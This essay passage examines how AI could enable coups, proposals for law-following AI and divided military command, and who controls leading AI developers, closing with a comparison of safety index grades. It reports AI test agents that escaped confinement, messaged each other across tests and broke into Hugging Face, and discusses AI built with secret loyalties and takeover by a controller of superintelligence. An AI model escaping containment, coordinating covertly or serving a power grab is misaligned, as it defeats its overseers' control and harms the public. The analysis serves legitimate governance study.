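Governments are interested in automation. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a Washington Post report on DOGE, the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led for the Trump administration. A US official watching DOGE's work told the newspaper that "the end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines". The paper also cites British plans for AI to take over some of the work of civil servants. But a government can want to save money on staff without wanting a civil service that is personally loyal to its leader. The danger in Forethought's scenario comes from the rule that puts the president's directives first.

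When the president proposes that rule, he still governs through people. Congress can refuse to fund the systems, judges can hear challenges, and officials can delay. All of them will have much less power once the systems are installed. If they treat the proposal as a question of cost and efficiency, they may miss the only good opportunity to stop it.

The army in this scenario still consists of people. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of one another, so a president would find it very hard to enlist them in a coup. But he thought current law might allow the military to program robot soldiers simply to obey the commander-in-chief.

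### What past coups can tell us

Forethought says its account of the risk applies to any political system, because someone could use AI to seize power in a democracy or an autocracy. That doesn't mean coups are equally likely in both, and historically their rates have differed greatly.

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have since become less common, though Powell and Thyne (2011) still counted seven from 2008 to 2010 in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. Davidson says they are very rare in robust democracies. Countries between democracy and autocracy may be the most exposed. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, which describes a student project, links declining democratic competition to a higher risk of coups, particularly in those countries. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on how leaders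 lose power, identifies military regimes as especially vulnerable.

The students also found that stronger judicial constraints were associated with a higher risk of coups. They suggest that rulers in some of these countries use the courts against their opponents. This is some evidence against the view that courts protect democracy, but a correlation from a student project is weaker evidence than Hill and Jones's finding that features of legal systems help to predict repression.

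*Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts*, a set of slides by the dissertation's author, reports that coup attempts seem to succeed about equally often in different kinds of regime. A likely explanation is that plotters seldom try where they expect to fail. The dissertation supports this, finding that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone attempts a coup. If so, democracies have few coups partly because potential plotters expect to lose. AI that made success look likely could lead to many more attempts, even if nobody became more ambitious.

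Coup plotters in mature democracies expect to lose because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers don't want to fight their comrades, so each tries to join the side that will win. If they all expect the others to stay loyal, each has a reason to stay loyal too. Robots programmed to obey a commander would do so regardless of what the other robots were likely to do. The low rate of coups in democracies is therefore very weak evidence about the risk of a coup in a democracy with a fully automated army.

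The usual figures also leave out the kind of coup that AI might help most. Powell and Thyne count illegal, overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive, which excludes cases where a president closes the legislature and stays in office. Researchers call this a self-coup, autocoup or executive coup, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* compiles separate data on such events from 1945 to 2024. Davidson thinks mature democracies are much less secure against executive coups than against military ones. His clearest example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020.

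Automation might make coups rarer in dictatorships, and this could be bad for the people living there. It matters who carries out a coup, which Albrecht and colleagues recorded for 1950 to 2017 in their Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset. A general might still be able to use an automated army if its systems took orders from generals, but a captain would have no company to lead. In Portugal in 1974, a movement of mostly junior officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than forty years, and the country held free elections a year later. Those officers could have done very little against a robot army that obeyed the dictator.

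Past coup rates still help predict what will happen while a country is deciding how to automate. During that period, a mature democracy has soldiers and officials who are used to putting the constitution above their superiors, and they may be able to block a dangerous system. If they fail, the country's long record without coups is no reason to expect it to stay safe.

### Does superintelligence end democracy by default?

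A stronger version of the commenter sanyer's worry about checks and balances is that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything) would by default end liberal democracy, no matter which country built it.

The argument's premise is that liberal democracy needs a balance of power in which no single wrongdoer can do too much damage. A superintelligence would let whoever controls it defeat any opposition. Suppose DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first one, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president sends troops to the datacentres, but the AI defeats them. Congress orders DARPA to hand over the system, but DARPA ignores the order. Democracy would then survive only if the person in control allowed it to. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its controller wants wouldn't help, because the AI in this scenario already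 does that.

Two things might preserve these limits. AI might improve slowly while many people have access to it, so that no new generation can overpower all the copies of the previous one. But wide access would also help people who want to misuse AI. Alternatively, the superintelligence might refuse orders that violate people's liberties. It would then have to resist anyone who tried to change that behaviour, so its makers couldn't correct a mistake in how they had defined those liberties.

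The main objection is that the DARPA story assumes one person already has uncontested control. A programme head depends on engineers, guards, an electricity supply and his own superiors until the AI can make him independent of them. If the system acts only when officials from several institutions approve, he doesn't control it alone. A rival developer with comparable AI could also help the president resist him.

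The assumption is still worth taking seriously because a small lead could grow in the way Amodei fears. If a small group gains sole control of AI that can defeat everyone else, no constitution can restrain it. Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how many developers stay close to the leader, and who has access to the best systems. Governments can influence all of these, so the country where AI is developed matters before any group gains that control.

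### AI that refuses illegal orders

AI could replace people who would have refused illegal orders. One response is to build AI that would refuse them too. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that will break the law for the people they serve. They propose "law-following AI" instead, which serves a person or organisation but won't act illegally on their behalf. They want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

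O'Keefe and colleagues think it is especially important that AI systems in government refuse illegal orders, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. The threat of a later lawsuit does little to deter an official who is immune, so the system has to refuse beforehand. The idea extends the ordinary law on agents (people who act on behalf of others), under which an employer shouldn't profit from having an employee break the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the long-standing assumption that agents keep their own duty to obey the law.

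Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is out of date, because AI systems can already read statutes and court decisions with some reliability, and future ones could look up changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them any official power. That would be the right test for the automated tax agency, since the president would be telling it to break the law.

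The tax example also shows how a law-following system could fail. American law forbids a president from asking any officer or employee of the tax agency to audit a particular taxpayer. An AI system is neither, so on a literal reading the ban wouldn't cover a request made directly to one. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes more generally that laws written for people may not cover actions that are harmless when a person takes them but harmful when AI takes them at superhuman speed or scale. Legal ideas such as intent are also hard to apply to AI.

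The president might not need to break the law. Governments have many powers they seldom use because they lack the staff, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader use them selectively against opponents. If the tax agency can find lawful grounds to audit almost anyone with complicated finances, each audit of an opposition donor may be legal on its own. The AI system could detect persecution only by comparing the donors it was auditing with those it was leaving alone.

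Someone must also decide what an unclear law means, and Forethought sees a danger in each of three approaches:

- AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. This would give the authors enormous power, since they might have had intentions that no other reader could find in the text.
- AI could defer to a committee, such as a supreme court. But a court could then seize power itself. If judges announced today that they were taking over the government, soldiers would ignore them, whereas fully deferential AI would obey.
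- AI could interpret the text for itself. Someone might then find a loophole that nobody had anticipated.

Forethought's firmest recommendation is to test AI systems and their rules on as many strange and disputed cases as possible. This is sensible, but testing can't cover every case. Human officials also struggle to interpret the law in a constitutional crisis, but they tend to disagree with one another, which slows down anyone trying to exploit the confusion. Copies of one model would probably all reach the same answer at once, so this delay would be lost.

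### Several suppliers and several commanders

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could carry out a coup by corrupting its own products. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers. If five arms companies all designed their drones with one developer's AI, that developer might be able to compromise every drone. For the same reason, Forethought is wary of merging a country's AI companies into one national project.

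This defends against secret loyalty but not singular loyalty, because if the government orders weapons that obey the president, even honest suppliers will all deliver them. Forethought therefore also wants to divide command. Each officer could control only a small group of weapons, so that a general would still have to go through human subordinates. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could act only after several people had approved the order, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch under human control and, more tentatively, a rule that autonomous weapons never fire on the country's own citizens.

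Dividing command among more people restores some of the human checks that automation removes. In the earlier calculation, raising the number of necessary people from 5 to 100 reduced the chance that all of them would comply from 90 percent to 13 percent. But human approval takes time, and an army that expects to fight faster machines will want to require fewer approvals. These rules would be under the most pressure during a war, when rulers are also most tempted to break their promises, as North and Weingast found with kings.

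### Amodei's proposals for civil liberties

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, put forward four ideas for limiting what governments do with AI:

- Autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, should answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal review panel or the courts might hold an off-switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority.
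- The law should ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country, for the police as well as the army.
- The government should lose its ability to buy the data that Americans give to private companies and analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulator's order, should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case.

The ban on domestic use is the simplest of these and perhaps the most valuable. It lets a country use autonomous weapons against an invader, but a government that wants to use force at home must ask human beings to do it. Compliance is fairly easy to check, since people would notice an armed drone over an American city. A president attempting a coup might ignore the ban, but it would still help if it kept him from having suitable weapons stationed and ready, and if it gave officers a clear legal reason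 to refuse him.

Giving judges an off-switch for an AI system limits a president only to the extent that the judges are independent and physically control the switch. If he can replace the judges, or if his staff maintain the equipment, he can block a shutdown.

The proposal on data deals with surveillance that is already legal. In his January essay, Amodei gave the example of a government recording every conversation people have in public places, which he thinks would probably be constitutional in the United States. In the past, nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Even if developers succeed in making AI obey the law, it would do this unless a law forbade it, so new limits on surveillance are necessary.

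Equal access to AI would help the donors in the tax example fight their audits, but they would still need a court willing to rule against the government. It would do less for people who never learn that the government is acting against them.

### What an authoritarian state could adopt

Forethought wrote its recommendations for democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply more widely. An authoritarian ruler would welcome some of the recommendations but could not accept others.

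| Measure | In an authoritarian state |
|---|---|
| Several suppliers of military AI | Attractive to a ruler who fears plots |
| Several people approve military orders | Possible if the leadership is collective |
| AI that follows the law | Possible, but the ruler can change the law |
| Ban on autonomous weapons at home | Easy to announce, hard for anyone to enforce |
| Courts that can switch weapons off | Needs courts independent of the ruler |
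| Equal AI for people facing the state | Needs courts willing to rule against the state |

AI weapons secretly loyal to someone else threaten a dictator as much as they threaten a president. Many dictators have kept a separate guard to protect them from their own army. Buying AI from rival suppliers would protect them in the same way, but it would not make their subjects any freer.

The value of law-following AI depends on what the law says and who can change it. In China, such AI could restrain junior officials, for instance by refusing to help a local police chief extort money. But Chinese law makes it a crime to incite subversion of state power, and the courts answer to the Party. AI that applied this law faithfully might prosecute more dissidents than human police officers, who sometimes choose not to enforce it.

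Senior party members might insist that several of them approve any major use of military AI, because each would fear what the leader could otherwise do to them. This rule would limit the leader without requiring elections or independent courts, but the members would have to impose it while the leader still needed them.

The measures that involve courts are much harder to apply to authoritarian states. If a state had judges who could switch off the ruler's weapons, and he obeyed them, it would no longer be fully authoritarian. Amodei hopes to change what such governments want by creating a coalition of democracies that would share chips and the benefits of AI, and would gradually admit other countries that accepted similar safeguards against repression. Some rulers might accept those terms. Others would rather keep control of their people than gain access to the chips, or would join and then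 break the rules. The other members would find it hard to check how a secretive government used AI on its own citizens.

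## Who gives the orders inside an AI developer

Bans on armed drones and courts that can switch off AI systems restrain governments. For now, though, companies train the most capable systems, and even in a democracy these companies aren't run democratically. The public doesn't elect their leaders and has no general right to know what they are building, and their staff can't vote out the chief executive.

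Some people conclude that a country's political system is a poor guide to how safe its AI developers are. If a few executives decide what the first transformative system will do and whom it will obey, their judgement and their company's rules could matter more than the national constitution. Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Amodei has a similar worry about his own industry. He points out that the East India Company and some Gilded Age American companies grew powerful enough to capture the state or act like one, and he fears that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

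### Who can dismiss the person at the top

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive and other managers run the business. At an AI developer, that includes training AI systems. A board may approve the money for a large training run, but managers decide when it starts, what the system learns from and whether to stop it. This is broadly true of every leading developer, but they differ much more in who can remove the person in charge.

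| Developer | Head | Who can dismiss him | Who chooses those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The company's board | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The company's board | A trust chooses most of them, and the founders control the election of the rest |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Sundar Pichai, head of the parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet's board, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin have the votes to elect |
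| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, on paper | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Elon Musk | The board of SpaceX, on paper | Musk |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Nobody inside the company | Liang |

The last column matters because directors seldom defy a person who can replace them. But even directors who don't owe their seats to the chief executive may be unable to remove him.

### Sam Altman's removal and return

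In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Microsoft and other investors had put in billions of dollars but could not vote for directors. The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four fired Altman, telling the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

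Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, though as a director he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Four days after the firing, Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

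The board had the legal power to fire Altman. He lost his job as soon as the directors voted, and the law firm that later reviewed the affair concluded that they had acted within their discretion. But the directors needed employees to keep working, much as a court needs officials to carry out its rulings. They also needed Microsoft to keep supplying computers, and both the staff and Microsoft preferred Altman.

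The episode doesn't prove that formal checks on AI companies are worthless, though people often cite it as proof. The review found that a breakdown in trust led to the firing, not a concern about AI safety, and the directors gave the staff almost no reasons. If they had published evidence that Altman was hiding a dangerous system, some of those 700 people might not have signed the letter.

AI could change how a dispute between a board and its chief executive ends. The employees' letter worked because OpenAI would have been worth little without the people who signed it. If AI systems did most of the research, employees could no longer rescue or stop a chief executive by threatening to leave. The outcome would then depend on whether the board could lock the chief executive out of the computers.

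Forethought describes how a developer might drift into this position. The developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to refuse unethical instructions too, but management argues that this would harm productivity and gets its way. The system might then agree to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI if no law forbade it. Forethought therefore wants developers' computer security to protect against their own senior executives as well as outsiders.

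### OpenAI since the crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The old structure had made investors nervous, and *The OpenAI Governance Transition* reports that SoftBank had made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a change of this kind.

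The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected, and they obtained concessions in return for letting the plan go ahead. The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) includes these terms:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and must ignore what shareholders would earn.
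- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, though he may attend its board meetings.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has criticised the restructuring as a major loss for the public, considers the rule about ignoring shareholders the most important concession. The Foundation's power to dismiss directors is weaker than its power to appoint them. The group pointed out in an earlier assessment that the right to dismiss is "non-exclusive", so another body can also remove a director the Foundation has chosen.

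The two boards also consist largely of the same people, so if the Foundation overruled the company, its directors would mostly be overruling themselves. OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors in mid-2026, including Altman, and all except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, were also directors of the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

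The committee has achieved more with its powers than the 2023 board did. Kolter testified in a lawsuit that it had formally asked for two models to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had objected. Delaying a model is less drastic than firing a chief executive, so employees have less reason to revolt against it. The delays may also have been short or inexpensive. OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee asked for them.

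In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confinement and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Not For Private Gain's account, many people could have intervened earlier. A team at OpenAI had noticed in May that agents from separate tests were exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI recognised that its agents were involved only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

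The power to halt a release was no use here, because the danger came from testing inside the company. The committee's remit also covers development, but its members are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether managers told them about the earlier escapes. According to Stokel-Walker, a group of employees assesses the risks of a release and makes recommendations, and Altman or someone he designates decides.

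In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked for the US government's AI standards centre, to its board and to the committee. He is only an observer on the company's board, which makes him the second Foundation director without a vote there. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Someone who says this publicly on joining is probably willing to say no to Altman, but he still needs others to tell him about the decisions he might oppose.

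### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, explains that this legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but leaves them answerable only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove most of its directors.

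If Anthropic's trustees came to believe that Amodei should stop a training run, they couldn't order him to stop it or dismiss him. The prospectus for the company's share sale denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace those directors with people who agree. Those four are a majority of the seven-member board, which could then stop the run or appoint a new chief executive.

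This works only if the trustees fill the board seats they control. In October 2026, before the share sale, one of those four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Amodei. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive breaks ties. Amodei could therefore have survived an attempt to remove him, unless some other rule kept him from voting on his own future.

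Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the sale gave its seven founders a single special share. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders, and the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

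Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's rules give formal power to much the same alliance that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The trust could then stop Amodei if he had lost the confidence of his colleagues, but probably not if they stood by him. That power would still have some value, because the trustees could act on an internal dispute that would otherwise go unresolved.

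The trustees answer to nobody outside the trust in any regular way. They elect their own successors, and the agreement that governs them isn't public. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who told Stokel-Walker that he finds the experiment one of the most interesting in corporate governance, also called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". At the time of the filing there were four:

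- Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Mowshowitz thinks these four people look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They have enough standing elsewhere to risk a quarrel with a chief executive, but they would need good technical advice to know when to do so. Anthropic's board does have a committee on safety and risk. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that its two members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Frazier has seen nothing that explicitly requires managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

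### Founders who hold the votes

At Google, Meta and xAI, no outside body chooses the directors. Google's founders, Page and Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. DeepMind's founders already saw this concentration of control as a problem when they sold their company to Google in 2014, and they obtained a promise of an ethics board. They later spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have made DeepMind more independent, but Google ended those talks in 2021. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, can refuse to start a training run, but Pichai, the chief executive of Google, can overrule or replace him.

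Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, and his special shares give him about three-fifths of the votes. Other shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals for one vote per share, but he has voted them down each time. If Zuckerberg orders a training run, a subordinate can resign or talk to a journalist, but nobody in the company can reverse the order against his will.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and dropped that status the next year. In February 2026 he merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, where he holds most of the votes. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discuss Musk's conflicts of interest and a requirement that AI start-ups have a board committee on security and safety. Such a committee would be more useful at a company like OpenAI than at one where a single person can replace the committee's members.

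These leaders have tiny winning coalitions, selectorate theory's term for the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. To win a shareholder vote, Zuckerberg and Musk each need only themselves, Page and Brin need each other, and Anthropic's founders need four of the seven to agree, while an American president needs tens of millions of voters. Executives also depend on their staff, as Altman's return to OpenAI showed, though automation could reduce that dependence.

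These differences support robo's claim on LessWrong that developers vary more within countries than between them. If the first builder is American, five trustees, a charity or nobody might be able to remove its head. However, the stronger arrangements depend on the country's courts. The trust's share matters to Anthropic's executives because an American court would enforce it against them, and disputes under OpenAI's agreement with California go to a court in San Francisco. A Chinese developer could copy either document, but it would be binding only as long as the Party allowed.

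### What the law can do from outside

Even a founder with every vote in his company has to obey the law. Regulators can fine the company, people it harms can sue, and prosecutors can charge him. An executive who planned a coup would be committing serious crimes, and the threat of prison may deter him if he expects courts to have power over him when his case comes up. It would deter him less if he expected to have a decisive lead by then.

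The law is slow compared with AI development. Shareholders sued Meta's directors in 2018 over its handling of users' data, and the case went to trial and settled in July 2025. The attorneys general spent nearly a year negotiating with OpenAI. Their agreement gives California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and a quarterly meeting with its senior managers. By contrast, about two months passed between the first messages among OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face. The agreement is better suited to protecting the company's structure than to stopping a test that is going wrong. It exists only because OpenAI began as a charity, so Google, Meta and xAI have no similar agreement.

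Secrecy makes the delay worse. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to judge how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little. The law does force some disclosure. Kolter revealed the two delayed models when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Anthropic described its voting rules because companies that sell shares to the American public must do so. Investors and voters can use such facts to press for better rules, but they usually learn them too late to affect the decision in question.

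Regulators might act sooner. A California law, SB 53, penalises developers that break their published safety frameworks. But developers write those frameworks themselves, and Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI wrote a second, narrower one to comply with the law, which mostly excludes models used only inside the company. Inc. Russia, citing the American outlet The Information, reports that the federal government still relies on developers to submit new models for testing voluntarily. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up their own standards body but haven't agreed on the main questions.

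A founder can also choose among legal systems. Musk moved SpaceX's legal home from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge struck down his pay at Tesla in 2024. OpenAI must at least notify California before moving its headquarters out of the state.

Outside checks work well on conduct that leaves documents and does damage slowly, such as a plan to take a charity's assets, but badly on a decision that a few people make in secret and can't reverse a month later. For such decisions, the argument that company structure matters more than the country's political system is largely right, at least in the United States today. Congress could change this by requiring outside testing before release and giving the government power to block a dangerous model, as Amodei has proposed.

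### Are Chinese founders less free?

Liang Wenfeng has at least as much freedom inside DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, as Zuckerberg has at Meta. He founded the company in 2023 with money from his hedge fund. Company records from early 2025 showed that he held about 84 percent of it, and he has no public shareholders to report to. In a 2024 interview he said that any researcher with an idea could use the training computers without asking permission.

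The Chinese Communist Party constrains the head of a Chinese AI company from outside. Its constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more party members. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, the party organisation has a weaker formal role. It is supposed to ensure that the company follows the law and the Party's policies, but its secretary is often one of the company's own managers, who may care as much about the business as about the Party.

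The state also buys special shares, usually about 1 percent of a subsidiary. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and named one of its three directors. A similar investor later bought into a media subsidiary of Alibaba, an online retailer that also develops AI. One director out of three can't win a vote alone, but he can read the board's papers and report on them, and the other directors know he represents the state investor. These shares have mainly concerned control over news and video, so they don't show that an official approves each training run.

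Informal pressure probably matters more than either. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted a record share sale by Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months and eventually gave up control of Ant. In 2018 regulators had shut down a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly the next day and promised to strengthen the Party's work inside the company.

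Chinese founders have less freedom than American ones on any matter the Party cares about, and the Party can stop them far faster than an American court could. This reduces the danger that a Chinese executive will use AI to seize power, because he would have to hide the attempt from a government that watches for rivals and can detain him without a judge's permission.

The Party's effect on the risk of losing control of an AI depends on whether its leaders notice and fear the danger. If they were convinced a system was dangerous, they could probably halt it within days. But Jack Ma lost his share sale after criticising officials, and other founders will have learned not to contradict the government in public. An engineer who thinks a project is unsafe may keep quiet if the Party wants it finished.

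The Party's power over founders does not protect the public from the Party. American executives can refuse a government request and ask a court to back them, though they may lose. If China's leadership wanted AI that made the Party's rule harder to challenge, Liang could object in private, but he would have no independent court to turn to and no safe way to tell the public.

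## What developers in each country put first

People who doubt that political systems matter much point to a developer's priorities as well as its chain of command. A company with a good board can still build dangerous AI if everyone in it cares mainly about speed, and a founder nobody can fire may be careful anyway.

If they are right, robo's claim about variance within countries should also hold for safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has figures that can test this.

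### How the index grades developers

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and sent every company a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then awarded letter grades in six domains:

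- Risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and whether outsiders can run tests too.
- Current harms, which covers scores on safety benchmarks and the company's record of incidents.
- Safety frameworks, the published rules for what a company will do as its models become more dangerous.
- Existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
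- Governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing.

Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted their grades into numbers, from 4 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averaged them within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Developer | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 |
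| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

### Comparing the spread with the gap

The five American developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are 2.01 apart, almost twice as much. Robo was right on the simplest reading of these figures.

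However, that reading compares the gap between two extremes with the gap between two averages, which exaggerates the differences among American developers. Across all pairs of American developers, the average difference is 1.00, about the same as the gap between the countries. If we pair each American developer with each Chinese one, the American scores higher in 13 of the 15 pairs. The exceptions are xAI against Z.ai and Alibaba. A developer's country is therefore quite a good guide to its likely grade, but an American developer can still do worse than most Chinese ones.

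Almost all the variation in scores is among the American developers. The Chinese scores lie within 0.41 of each other, perhaps because the developers follow the same rules and do little beyond them. The Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. But three companies are a small sample, and the index leaves out large Chinese developers such as ByteDance and Moonshot.

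The first builder will probably be one of the developers near the front, so they deserve more attention than the national averages. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are within 0.65 of each other, and the lowest of them is 1.13 above the best Chinese developer. Among the likely first builders, then, the country makes more difference than the company, though that would change if xAI took the lead.

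The scores don't show that democracy made the top three more careful. Mistral comes last although it is based in a democracy in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. The founders of the top three also talked about the dangers of very advanced AI years before most of the industry did, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that put more emphasis on safety. A free country makes it easier to found such a company and to argue in public about the risks of AI, but three companies with overlapping circles of founders are weak evidence that free countries regularly produce them.

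### Published documents and actual practice

The institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, so its experts can't easily distinguish a developer that does little from one that says little. Nor can they verify what companies claim. They could not assess, for example, how well a developer protects its models from theft. This matters for the comparison between countries because American developers publish far more. Averaging the published letter grades by country shows how much the gap varies from one domain to another:

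| Domain | American average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |

These averages are approximate because letter grades are less precise than the underlying scores. The gap nearly disappears for current harms, the domain that depends most on how models behave and least on what companies write about themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba both get a C- there, ahead of Meta and xAI.

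That near-tie may make the Chinese companies look better than they are. Part of the grade depends on publicly reported incidents, and American journalists and courts uncover more of those. The experts marked Meta down partly because of a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. We also learn little about loss of control from benchmarks for toxic or biased answers. On existential safety, which is closer to that risk, every Chinese developer gets an F, but no American one does better than a D+. One expert called Anthropic's plan for that risk "sensible but entirely inadequate."

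Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's own interests. It gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it helped to organise, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The institute did give the experts a summary of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies purely by American customs.

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 Chinese models released since 2021 and could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine had results by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. The total includes many releases that were not major new models, and SemiAnalysis offered no equivalent figure for American developers. More significantly, it found no major Chinese developer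 that had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

Publishing tests doesn't guarantee safety either. The experts rated OpenAI best at risk assessment, but its agents broke into Hugging Face weeks after the cutoff for evidence. The experts had already noticed that OpenAI finished external testing only after a period of broad internal use. That was a weakness despite the company's good documentation, and its grade barely reflected how serious the weakness was.

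### Testing the models directly

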